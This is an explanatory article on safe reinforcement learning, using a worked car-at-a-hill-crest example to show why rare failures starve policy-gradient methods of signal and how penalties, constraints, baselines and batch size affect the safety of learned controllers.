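# Rare Failures in Training and the Safety of Learned Control Policies

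## What counts as a rare failure, and what would make a learned controller safe?

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program that steers a car or balances a robot acts, receives a numerical reward based on what happens next, and adjusts its own settings to collect more reward in future. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot and a small drone this way in simulation, and both then worked on real hardware without further training. They start from a common complaint in the field, that the standard algorithms optimise the task without guaranteeing safety during or after learning. One reason is that a learner improves from the events it experiences, and in many settings a collision or a fall hardly ever happens.

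The state is the situation at a given moment, such as the car's position and speed and the traffic around it. An action is what the controller does next. The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to what it does. During training the policy is usually partly random. The network outputs a probability for each possible action and the controller draws one, so it tries different actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a walk that ends when the robot falls or time runs out. The return is the total reward collected in the episode, often with later rewards counting slightly less. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process. The learner usually does not know these transition probabilities and has to learn about them by acting.

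A failure is an event the controller must avoid, and the failure probability is the chance that an episode under a given policy ends in failure. Whether a failure is rare depends on how its probability compares with the number of episodes the learner goes through, not on a fixed threshold. One fall in 10,000 walks is rare for a robot that trains on 500 real walks, but a simulator that runs a billion walks will produce about 100,000 falls.

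### A car at the crest of a hill

In a simple example, a car nears the crest of a hill, and the road beyond is hidden. A stopped vehicle is there with probability $p = 1/10{,}000$. The policy slows the car with probability $q$ and otherwise keeps its speed. Slowing always prevents a collision but carries a penalty of 1 for lost time. Keeping speed when the vehicle is there causes a collision, which carries a penalty of $C = 50{,}000$. Each approach to the crest is one episode.

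| Beyond the crest | What the car does | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | Slows | $(1-p)\,q$ | −1 |
| Clear road | Keeps speed | $(1-p)(1-q)$ | 0 |
| Stopped vehicle | Slows | $p\,q$ | −1 |
| Stopped vehicle | Keeps speed | $p\,(1-q)$ | −50,000 |

The last row gives the failure probability, $p(1-q)$. A car that never slows collides once in 10,000 approaches on average, and a car that slows half the time collides once in 20,000. The car's observations are the same in all four rows until it decides, so interpreting the scene better will not help. It has to learn a value of $q$ from experience.

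### How a policy gradient learns

Policy-gradient methods estimate, from sampled episodes, how a small change in the policy's parameters would alter its expected return. Call the parameters (the network's weights) $\theta$, the expected return $J(\theta)$, and the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The central identity, the score-function or likelihood-ratio formula, is

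$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big],$$

where $G$ is the return of the episode and the expectation runs over episodes that the current policy generates. In words: for each action taken, find the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely (this direction is the score), multiply by how well the episode went, and average over episodes.

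The probability of a whole episode is the product of the chance of the starting state, the chance that the policy picks each action, and the chance that the world responds as it did. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the other terms vanish on differentiation, and the method needs no model of friction or of other drivers. Bista (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning* that the return enters the formula only as a number that weights the score. A collision therefore affects the estimate only by lowering the return of the episode in which it occurs.

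Bista gives the example of a policy that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the network produces these probabilities through a softmax, the usual function for turning arbitrary scores into probabilities, and the controller draws the middle action. If the return is 10 and the step size is 0.1, one update on those scores raises the middle action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.68 and lowers the other two. A return of −10 would instead lower it to about 0.32. The update doesn't depend on the returns the other two actions would have produced.

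In practice nobody can compute the expectation, so the algorithm works in a loop. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, sets it out for REINFORCE, the oldest method of the family. Start with some parameters. Collect a batch of $M$ complete episodes with the current policy. Work out the returns, then form the average

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} G^{(i)} \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

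and update the parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \hat g$, with $\alpha$ the step size. Then throw the batch away and collect a new one, because the policy has changed and the old episodes no longer show how it behaves. Lee's own version credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the company's introductory course on the subject, explains why: rewards from before an action add nothing to the estimate on average, only noise.

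The estimate $\hat g$ is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the batches the current policy might have produced equals the true gradient. Lee points out that the estimate from any one batch can still differ from the true gradient, and training uses one batch at a time.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used descendant. It reuses each batch for a few rounds of updates and clips the objective, which leaves little incentive to move an action's probability far from its value when the batch was collected. Clipping makes learning steadier, but Lee states explicitly that neither clipping nor a random policy guarantees safety. He also advises engineers to track violations separately from the return, since a rising return can hide loopholes.

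### A price or a limit

The 50,000 in the hill-crest example is a reward penalty, a number the designer subtracts from the reward when something bad happens. Penalties are easy to add and often work, but a policy that maximises return will incur the penalty whenever doing so brings in more reward on average. In Bista's example, a collision carries a penalty of −100. The controller may still collide if it predicts more reward elsewhere, or if its learned predictions are poor in situations it has rarely encountered. The designer may also have picked the wrong number.

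The usual alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds to the ordinary decision process one or more cost signals $c_i(s,a)$, kept apart from the reward, and a limit $d_i$ for each. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_{C_i}$ the expected total of the $i$-th cost, both usually discounted. For the car, the reward would be −1 for slowing, the cost 1 for a collision, and the constraint $p(1-q) \le d$. A limit of one collision per 100,000 approaches admits only policies with $q$ of at least 0.9. The designer no longer has to say how bad a crash is in units of lost time, only how many crashes are tolerable, which is at least a question that a regulator could answer. The learner's position improves less than one might hope. It still has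 to estimate the expected cost from sampled episodes, and if those contain no collisions the estimate is zero.

A limit on expected cost also differs from a limit on failure probability, though people often treat the two as the same. Mestres and colleagues stress the difference. Suppose the cost counts every time step a robot spends in a forbidden zone, and the limit is an average of 0.01 per episode. A robot that enters the zone for one step in every 100 episodes meets the limit exactly. So does a robot that spends 100 steps there in one of every 10,000 episodes, though its failure probability is 100 times lower. With this undiscounted count, the average can never be smaller than the failure probability, so the limit does cap that probability, but the actual probability may be far below the cap.

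Even that does not hold when the cost is discounted. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the popular version of the constraint a discount factor below 1, largely because the safety cost then has the same mathematical form as the reward, so the same methods can handle both. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start, though it is no less harmful. Expected cost equals failure probability when the cost is undiscounted and is 1 for an episode with a failure and 0 for one without, as it does for the car on the hill.

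### Three things that "safe" can mean

Even after establishing the failure probability, one still has to specify what it applies to. The literature uses "safe" for at least three quantities, and a controller can do well on one and badly on another.

One meaning of "safe" is that few failures occur during training. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, define safe exploration as minimising the harm that arises from the learning process itself. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, while the company was logging road miles to collect data for its models. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The case shows that gathering training data on public roads can kill people. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because it involved a test fleet rather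 than a policy trying out random actions. This meaning of "safe" matters much less when training takes place in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time.

Researchers who care about training failures disagree about how strict to be. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists some formulations that impose a limit at every step, with planetary exploration and healthcare in mind. Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee: if the first policy meets the limit, then with high probability every intermediate policy stays close to it. This guarantee concerns the rate of failures, so with a limit of one failure per 100 episodes, 1,000 episodes per update and 500 updates, a learner could stay within the limit throughout and still fail 5,000 times.

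"Safe" can also mean that the final policy has a low failure probability once training has stopped. That probability can depend heavily on whether the deployed controller still acts randomly. Engineers often switch off the randomness so that the controller always takes its most probable action. *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines a policy as safe if, run this way, it selects a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists. Suppose one car slows with probability 0.6 in training and another with probability 0.4. Their failure probabilities in training are close, at 0.4 and 0.6 per 10,000 approaches. Without the randomness, the first car always slows and never collides, while the second never slows and collides once in 10,000 approaches. Lee therefore recommends testing the deployed behaviour directly instead of inferring it from the training runs. *SafeAdapt*'s definition also allows no exceptions,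 so a failure probability is a more workable standard for a controller that meets more states than anyone could check.

The remaining meaning is a low failure probability in the deployed system, including any safety filter, a mechanism that replaces proposed actions it classifies as unsafe. *RECREG* (2026), for example, uses the filtered policy in both training and deployment. The task policy acts only while the system remains in a region from which a backup policy can, by current estimates, keep it safe. The system's failure probability is what matters to a passenger, but it is a poor guide to what the network has learned. If the hill-crest car has a rule that forces it to brake before every blind crest, the system's failure probability is zero even if the underlying policy has $q = 0$. Without the filter, or in places its rule does not cover, the system's failure probability is again that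 of the policy alone.

These three quantities are often confused with one another. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of the field as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints "during training and deployment". That is a fine aspiration but a misleading description of what methods deliver. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) argue that existing approaches inherently struggle to keep a policy safe from learning through to operation, and offer their own method as a remedy. A result about one of the three quantities is not evidence about the others until somebody has measured them.

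### Two ways for a failure to become rare

The hill-crest failure probability, $p(1-q)$, is small when either factor is small. The hazard may be rare, so that $p$ is tiny whatever the car does, or it may be common but the policy is good at avoiding it, so that $1-q$ is tiny.

Two cars can collide equally often but differ greatly in their exposure to a hazard, meaning how often the hazardous situation appears in their data. For example, one car might never slow at crests and drive where stopped vehicles lie beyond one crest in 10,000. The other might slow at 9,998 crests in 10,000 and drive where stopped vehicles lie beyond every second crest. Both collide once in 10,000 approaches. Over those approaches, the careless car encounters about one stopped vehicle and hits it, while the careful car encounters about 5,000 and stops for nearly all of them. The careful car's exposure to the hazard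 is thousands of times greater. If both moved to a road with more stopped vehicles, only the careless car would become much more dangerous.

Real driving involves both kinds of rarity. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) attributes the first kind to the variety of road conditions, because weather, infrastructure and the habits of other road users combine in so many ways that any particular dangerous combination, such as an unfamiliar object that the car misidentifies, is very unlikely. The "curse" also includes the second kind, since a car that drives more safely produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. In the hill example, as $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.99, collisions fall from one in 20,000 approaches to one in a million, while stopped vehicles stay just as common.

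The distinction matters because a simulator's designer can raise $p$ at will, for example by putting a stopped vehicle beyond every tenth crest. Raising $1-q$ would also produce more collisions to learn from, but only by making the car drive worse.

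## Why do rare failures give a policy gradient so little to learn from?

The best action at the hill crest is easy to calculate. Slowing always incurs a penalty of 1. Keeping speed causes a collision once in 10,000 approaches, with a penalty of 50,000, so its average penalty is 5 and the car should slow. But a policy-gradient method has to learn this from batches of sampled episodes, and very few batches contain a collision.

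### A thousand approaches to the crest

Suppose a single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of slowing through the logistic function, $q = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so a higher $\theta$ makes slowing more likely. The score is $1-q$ when the car slows and $-q$ when it keeps its speed, or +0.5 and −0.5 at $q = 0.5$.

Each episode contributes its return multiplied by its score. Slowing contributes −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Keeping speed on a clear road contributes nothing, because the return is zero. A collision contributes −50,000 × −0.5 = +25,000, and at $q = 0.5$ one happens every 20,000 approaches on average. The true gradient is therefore

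$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{0.5 \times (-0.5)}_{\text{slowing}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{20{,}000} \times 25{,}000}_{\text{collisions}} = -0.25 + 1.25 = +1.$$

It is positive, so the right update makes slowing more likely.

A batch of 1,000 episodes has a $(1 - 1/20{,}000)^{1{,}000}$, or about 95%, chance of containing no collision. In such a batch, roughly half the episodes contribute −0.5 and the rest zero, so the estimate is close to −0.25 and the update makes slowing less likely. A single collision adds 25,000/1,000 = 25, which raises the estimate to nearly +25. Batches contain 0.05 collisions on average, so the average estimate is 0.05 × 25 − 0.25 = +1. Although the estimator is unbiased, it has the wrong sign in about 95% of batches.

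The wrong estimates from collision-free batches also cluster tightly around −0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so an engineer who judged the error from one such batch would think the gradient was known very precisely. Across all batches the standard deviation is 5.6, about 700 times larger. The average return measured in a collision-free batch is also misleading. It is about −0.5 when the true figure is −3, and it rises towards zero as the car slows less.

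Failures can be rarer than in the example. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated a self-driving car in traffic modelled on recorded human driving and found $1.58 \times 10^{-7}$ crashes per 400-metre test. If a learner failed that rarely and trained on batches of 1,000 episodes, its first crash would take about 6,300 batches on average.

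The stopped vehicle is what Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call a significant rare event, a condition that seldom occurs but whose return, good or bad, is large enough to matter to the average. Their examples are a robot that is closer to an obstacle than its position estimate indicates and a helicopter in unusual wind. They warn that a policy gradient that samples such conditions at their natural rate may never encounter them in training and may converge to a highly suboptimal policy. They add that estimating the expected return by sampling also takes prohibitively many episodes, so the engineer can't easily check whether this has happened.

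### The theorem behind the "curse of rarity"

Liu and Feng base their "curse of rarity" on a theorem about gradient estimates of this kind. They treat training as maximising an average over data $X$, and write $Y$ for the gradient that one piece of data contributes. (For the car, $Y$ is the return times the score.) They then split the data into normal events $A$ and critical events $B$, with critical events making up a small share $\rho$ of the whole, and compare two estimators:

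$$\tilde\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i, \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i \, \mathbb{I}_B(X_i).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}_B$ is 1 for critical data and 0 otherwise, so $\hat\mu$ is the ordinary estimate with every normal contribution set to zero. Both estimators divide by $n$, the total number of samples, so the second needs as much driving as the first.

The theorem first assumes that the normal data contribute zero on average, $\mathbb{E}[Y\,\mathbb{I}_A] = 0$. Both estimators are then unbiased, and $\hat\mu$ has a variance no larger than that of $\tilde\mu$. This is because normal contributions that cancel on average still vary from sample to sample, which adds noise but no signal.

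A further assumption turns this into a number. If squared gradients are on average the same size for critical and normal data, so that $\mathbb{E}[Y^2\,\mathbb{I}_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu).$$

The per-sample variance of the critical-only estimator is $\rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the true gradient. This is at most $\rho\,(\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mu^2)$, or $\rho$ times the ordinary estimator's variance. If one sample in a million is critical ($\rho = 10^{-6}$), the ordinary estimator has at least a million times the variance of the critical-only one.

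Liu and Feng also say that the variance grows "exponentially" with rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm, $r = -\log_{10}\rho$. The ratio of the ordinary variance to the critical-only variance therefore grows in inverse proportion to the probability $\rho$. A bound on this ratio doesn't establish which variance changes. Liu and Feng interpret it as growth in the ordinary variance, provided that the critical-only variance doesn't shrink as events become rarer. But if the typical size of a gradient is fixed, the critical-only variance does shrink, in proportion to $\rho$. The ordinary variance then stays roughly the same and the signal falls.

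That is no comfort to the learner. Let $v$ be the average squared gradient and $m$ the average gradient of a critical event. The true gradient is then $\mu = \rho m$, and for one sample

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\mu)}{\mu^2} \approx \frac{v}{\rho^2 m^2}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} \approx \frac{v}{\rho\, m^2}.$$

Ordinary noise grows as $1/\rho^2$ relative to the signal. Discarding the normal data removes only one factor of $1/\rho$, because critical events still have to occur before anyone can average them. Liu and Feng make the related point in the 2022 preprint of the paper that a small gradient lowers the signal-to-noise ratio, as does a large variance.

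### Do the assumptions hold?

Liu and Feng's assumptions fail at the hill crest. An approach is critical if a stopped vehicle is waiting, so $\rho = 1/10{,}000$. Normal approaches contribute −0.25 to the gradient on average, and critical approaches contribute +1.25. Liu and Feng allow a nonzero normal contribution if it is "dramatically smaller" than the critical one, but here it is a fifth of the critical one in magnitude, which is hardly a dramatic difference.

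The −0.25 is the penalty for slowing, and nearly all the evidence about it is in the normal data. Averaged over all approaches, slowing is worthwhile if the penalty is below 5. If a learner used only critical approaches, that threshold would rise to 50,000, and it would learn to brake at every crest, even where braking did far more harm than good.

The equal-size assumption fails by a wider margin. Critical approaches make up 0.01% of the data but account for more than 99.999% of the average squared gradient, because the designer penalizes collisions so heavily. The variance per episode is about 31,249 for the ordinary estimator and 31,248 for the critical-only estimator, whereas the theorem's formula predicts a reduction by a factor of at least 10,000. Almost all the noise in this example comes from whether the batch happens to include a collision, so discarding data from clear roads barely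 reduces it.

Liu and Feng argue that squared gradients are roughly independent of criticality early in training, when their size depends largely on the network's random starting weights. This is plausible when the rare event carries a moderate reward and ordinary episodes are also noisy, but becomes less so as the designer raises the penalty to match the event's rarity.

Separating critical from noncritical data is also harder than it looks. Liu and Feng argue in their preprint that the critical set should include near misses as well as crashes, because the gradient depends on both what the car did right and what it did wrong. Even a drive that ends in a crash may contain long stretches where nothing critical happens.

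Feng and colleagues handle those stretches by classifying single states instead of whole drives. They call a state uncritical if every action available there leads to the same expected return. Scores average to zero in any state, so an uncritical state contributes zero to the gradient on average, and the first assumption holds by construction. In practice, they identify critical states using a rough upper estimate of the chance of a crash within a short horizon, such as the next second.

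Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a neural network to make a simulated self-driving car crash. The network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car over 400 metres of three-lane highway, choosing among 33 manoeuvres for each vehicle every tenth of a second. The reward was +20 if the car crashed and 0 otherwise. They ran PPO once on all the data and once on critical states only. Restricting the data to critical states removed 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of time steps. PPO made no progress on the full data but learned to cause crashes when trained on the critical states.

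This is good evidence that uninformative data can swamp a policy gradient in a realistic traffic simulation. But the network was rewarded for crashes, and its manoeuvres did not themselves affect its reward, so discarding ordinary driving removed nothing it needed to learn. A car learning to *avoid* crashes has to weigh safety against progress. The method would discard nothing at the crest of the hill, because slowing and keeping speed have different expected returns there. On a longer drive, it could discard data from the empty road leading up to the hill.

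### The signal shrinks as the policy improves

Han and Yang (2026) provide a convenient measure in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*. Their ratio is the variance of the estimate divided by the squared size of the true gradient. For the car, to a very good approximation, the ratio for a single episode is

$$\mathrm{NSR} \approx \frac{1}{p(1-q)}\left(\frac{pC}{pC-1}\right)^2.$$

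The first factor is one over the failure probability. When $pC = 5$, the second factor is about 1.56. Averaging over a batch of $M$ episodes divides the ratio by $M$.

| Probability of slowing, $q$ | Failure probability | True gradient | Batches of 1,000 with no collision | Estimate from such a batch | Noise-to-signal ratio, one episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 | +1.00 | 95.1% | −0.25 | 31,000 |
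| 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 | +0.36 | 99.0% | −0.09 | 156,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 1,000,000 | +0.04 | 99.9% | −0.01 | 1,560,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure probability makes the ratio ten times worse. Increasing the penalty helps very little, because it can bring the second factor down from 1.56 towards 1 but never below, and it does not change how many batches contain a collision.

Part of the shrinkage is harmless, since a good policy has less left to gain. Going from $q = 0.99$ to $q = 0.999$ raises the expected return by only 0.036 and cuts collisions from one in a million approaches to one in ten million. That reduction may be what matters to a passenger, but it gives a method that maximizes expected return very little to learn from.

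The problem remains when failures are kept separate from the reward, as in a constrained Markov decision process. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), which concerns cost functions learned from human preferences, proves why. Scores average to zero, so the gradient of the expected cost is the covariance between cost and score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the standard deviation of the cost times the typical size of the score. The paper concludes that the learned cost should be trained to vary more. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its variance is $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the failure probability, so the bound on the gradient shrinks as failures get rarer. The bound is loose. For the car at $q = 0.5$ it is about 0.0035, while the gradient of the failure probability has a size of 0.000025.

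Noise can grow late in training even without rare failures. Han and Yang calculated their ratio exactly for systems with linear or polynomial dynamics, smooth costs and no rare catastrophes, and found that it typically rises as the policy nears the optimum. The optimal policy in their linear systems is deterministic. As the policy loses its randomness, its actions vary less, so the learner has less to compare, and REINFORCE multiplies the little variation that remains by ever larger scores. In one test, on a simple system that the controller pushes towards a target, descent along the exact gradient converged smoothly, while methods using sampled gradients began to oscillate near the optimum. Both effects occur at the hill crest, where the factor $1/p$ comes from the rarity of the hazard and the factor $1/(1-q)$ comes from a policy that hardly ever tries keeping its speed.

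### An experiment that varied rarity

Few controlled experiments vary only how rare an event is. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2021) reports one, using a task from theoretical biology. An agent meets one potential partner per time step, may cooperate with only one per episode, and must decide how much effort to invest and whom to accept. With probability $p$ the partner is willing in principle. Otherwise it refuses whatever the agent does, and the reward is zero. The willing partners come in 31 types that invest between 0 and 15, and each accepts only an agent that invests at least as much as it does. The best strategy is to invest 10 and wait for a partner that also invests 10, which gives a reward of 50.

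Ecoffet and colleagues tested $p$ at 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. They set the maximum episode length to $100/p$ steps, so an agent that kept waiting would meet 100 willing partners on average in every condition. They compared PPO, with a small network and a large one, against CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. CMA-ES generates 14 candidate policies, scores each on one whole episode, and shifts its search towards the highest-ranked candidates, without computing a gradient. They ran each method 24 times at each setting, with 200,000 episodes per run.

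| Share of willing partners | CMA-ES | PPO, large network | PPO, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ($p = 1$), median score of the final policies | 47.6 | 47.0 | 45.6 |
| One in ten ($p = 0.1$), average score | 46.2 | 35.7 | 24.9 |

When all partners were willing, the methods performed about equally well. When only one in ten was willing, CMA-ES performed almost as well as before, but PPO did badly. Many of the small-network policies ended up accepting any willing partner. Their runs got stuck on a plateau at a reward of about 30 and escaped it less often as $p$ fell.

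A full-length episode offered as many opportunities at $p = 0.1$ as at $p = 1$, so CMA-ES, which scores whole episodes, had about as much information at both values. PPO updated after every 4,000 time steps, and a batch that held 4,000 willing partners at $p = 1$ held about 400 at $p = 0.1$. PPO therefore struggled because its information was spread thinly over many updates, not because there was too little overall.

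The experiment gives only limited support for using evolution instead of policy gradients when the rare events are failures. One event in ten is very common compared with collisions. The rare event is also an opportunity, and missing it earns zero reward, whereas ordinary episodes at the hill crest push the policy in the wrong direction. Willing partners also turn up at the same rate however good the agent becomes. This is true of stopped vehicles too, but the rate of collisions depends on the policy. Ecoffet and colleagues draw a similar distinction between rare events, which will eventually occur, and sparse rewards, which depend on the policy and may never come.

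CMA-ES would not keep its advantage at the crest either. With 14 candidates and one approach each, at most about one generation in 700 would contain a collision. The method also uses only the ranking of the scores, so a return of −50,000 would have the same effect as any other last-place score. In nearly every generation, the candidates that kept their speed would rank above those that slowed. The search would therefore settle on never slowing, whereas the policy gradient is at least correct on average.

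### What baselines, critics and larger batches can repair

The standard way to reduce noise in a policy gradient is to subtract a number, called a baseline, from the return before multiplying it by the score. The estimate stays unbiased, again because scores average to zero. For the car at $q = 0.5$, the best constant baseline is the expected return, −3. Subtracting it lowers the variance from 31,249 to about 31,247. A collision-free batch still gives −0.25 on average. Baselines remove noise that is common to all episodes, such as a route that is slow whatever the driver does, so they help little with collisions, which occur in only a few episodes.

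A learned value function, or critic, can remove much more of the noise in the gradient. It estimates the expected return of each action, and the learner uses this estimate in place of the return it observed. If the critic correctly estimates −1 for slowing and −5 for keeping speed, then with a baseline of −3 every episode gives a gradient of exactly +1, whether or not a vehicle was there.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general result of this type for learners that maximise the probability of staying safe throughout an episode. The plain estimator multiplies scores by 1 if the episode was safe and by 0 if it wasn't, so an unsafe episode adds nothing to the gradient estimate. The paper replaces this 1 or 0 with the probability of remaining safe from the current state and action onwards, which lowers the variance and lets the safe part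 of a failed episode contribute to the estimate.

The theorem uses the true probability, but a learner has to estimate it from the same scarce failures. Suppose the critic has been trained only on collision-free approaches. It then assigns a value of 0 to keeping speed and −1 to slowing, and with a baseline of −0.5 every episode gives a gradient of exactly −0.25. This gradient is also free of noise, but it has the wrong sign. Feng and colleagues describe the same difficulty in driving. When crashes are rare and the immediate reward is nearly always zero, most of the critic's values are still the random numbers it started with, and methods that compute each value from the next one spread those numbers to other values. Similarly, Han and Yang conclude that an exact baseline can stop the noise in their linear systems from blowing up as the policy becomes deterministic, but a baseline with a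 lasting error may not. In the partner-choice experiment, PPO fell behind even with a critic, though Ecoffet and colleagues report that it did no better without one.

Critics have two advantages over REINFORCE. REINFORCE discards each batch after one update, whereas a critic can retain the effect of a collision over many later updates if it learns slowly enough not to forget. A critic can also learn from warning signs. If collisions usually follow from driving too close to the car in front, a critic that has learned how dangerous a short gap is can penalise short gaps even in drives that end safely. This does not help at the hill crest, where no warning sign precedes the hazard.

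A larger batch is more likely to contain a collision. At $q = 0.5$, about 14,000 episodes are enough for half the batches to contain one, and about 60,000 for 95% of them. At those sizes, one collision is enough to give the gradient estimate the right sign. Estimating the gradient's size accurately takes larger batches. The noise falls to the level of the signal at about 31,000 episodes and to a tenth of it at about 3.1 million. The required batch size also grows as the policy improves. At $q = 0.99$, it takes about 3 million episodes for 95% of batches to give an estimate with the right sign, compared with 60,000 at $q = 0.5$.

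Han and Yang studied a small nonlinear system in which a single bad update near the optimum could wreck the policy. A larger batch delayed this collapse, but only the exact gradient, which is unavailable in real training, prevented it.

A smaller step size has much the same effect as a larger batch. If the policy barely changes from one update to the next, twenty updates on 1,000 episodes add up to roughly one update on 20,000, and the rare +25 outweighs the many −0.25s. This is why an unbiased estimate is useful in practice, but the learner must apply the rare large updates at full size. Gradient clipping, a common safeguard against unstable training, prevents that. Neither a smaller step size nor a larger batch produces more collisions per million approaches. The training conditions have to change for that to happen, for instance through importance sampling, in which a simulator presents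 the stopped vehicle more often and each such episode gets less weight.

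## Can training converge and still leave an unsafe policy?

With unbiased gradients, small steps and enough episodes, the hill-crest car will eventually learn to slow down. In practice, the return often levels off and the updates shrink, which an engineer would normally take for success, while the policy still causes collisions. More data would fix some of these cases, but in others the policy is already optimal for the objective the designer specified.

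### When the best policy is unsafe

If the designer sets the collision penalty at 9,000 instead of 50,000, keeping speed incurs an average penalty of 0.9 and slowing still incurs 1, so the policy with the highest expected return never slows. A perfect learner with unlimited data would converge to that policy and collide once in 10,000 approaches. Slowing is the better choice only if $pC > 1$, so $C$ has to exceed $1/p = 10{,}000$. This threshold rises as the hazard becomes rarer. A designer who believes that one crest in 1,000 hides a stopped vehicle would calculate a threshold of 1,000. If they then set the penalty at 5,000 to leave a margin, the car would still never slow.

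Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out when some finite penalty is certain to be large enough. They separate the states from which a controller can still avoid failure for ever from the doomed states, in which nothing it does will help. A robot that has just driven off a shelf is doomed, though it hasn't yet hit the floor. The penalty has to make every step into a doomed state worth less than staying out. With a discount factor $\gamma$ per step, any penalty above

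$$C^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\Delta}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

is enough. $T$ is the longest time for which a doomed system can put off failure, and $R$ is the highest reward per step that it can collect meanwhile. $\Delta$ is the highest reward for any unsafe step minus the lowest reward for a safe one. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state that is not yet doomed, assuming safe control from there on.

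The factor $1/\gamma^T$ can be very large. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a fall that takes 50 steps, it is 194, because discounting shrinks a penalty that far ahead almost to nothing. The penalty needed for safety also depends on the rewards. In a simplified model of a satellite, with $\gamma = 0.6$, Massiani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for staying near the target height at any speed, including speeds from which the satellite could no longer recover. Safety then required a penalty of 111. When they instead subtracted 1 for moving fast and a further amount for using thrust, the required penalty was 136. Negative rewards during safe operation raise the threshold because failure ends them. When the only reward was for reaching the target, any penalty above zero was enough.

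Above the threshold, a larger penalty does not change which controller is best, but the theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, bounded rewards, a limit on $T$ and an exactly optimal controller. Neural networks violate the assumption of exact optimality, because adjusting the value of a doomed state also shifts the values of nearby safe states. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty suffices for neural networks. The hill crest example violates the assumption of deterministic dynamics, because the stopped vehicle is there by chance. Its threshold is $1/p$, which grows without limit as the hazard becomes rarer.

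The theorem also covers only designers who want no failures at all. If the limit is one collision in 100,000 approaches, the best policy slows with probability 0.9, but no penalty makes it the only best policy. With a penalty below 10,000 the best policy never slows, above 10,000 it always slows, and at exactly 10,000 every value of $q$ gives the same expected return. A penalised version of PPO avoids this by penalising only the part of the expected cost that exceeds the limit. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) points out that this method matches the constrained problem only if its penalty exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, and that the method gives no range for choosing the penalty. The multiplier is the reward gained per unit by which the limit is relaxed. At the crest it is again 10,000, so the designer still has to know $p$.

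In practice designers guess, and Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) tested four guesses in *OptLayer*. They trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach random targets without touching an obstacle. Every step carried a penalty equal to the distance from the target, and every step within 3 centimetres of it earned a bonus of 2. A collision ended the episode, which otherwise ran for 200 steps. They trained each setting for 15,000 episodes and averaged the results over three random seeds.

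With a collision penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. It moved quickly toward the target and sometimes hit the obstacle, which started a new episode. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but the penalty of 200 halved the number of collisions. With a penalty of 1,000, the arm collided less but stayed near its starting position and did not move to the targets.

The result at 20 fits the theory, since a collision also ended the distance penalties. The result at 1,000 looks more like a failure of learning. A larger penalty should not change the best controller where a safe route exists, but a policy that still acts at random while learning will sometimes stray into the obstacle, so it does better to stay away. Collisions were common in this task, so the experiment is evidence about how heavily to penalize failures, not about the effect of their being rare.

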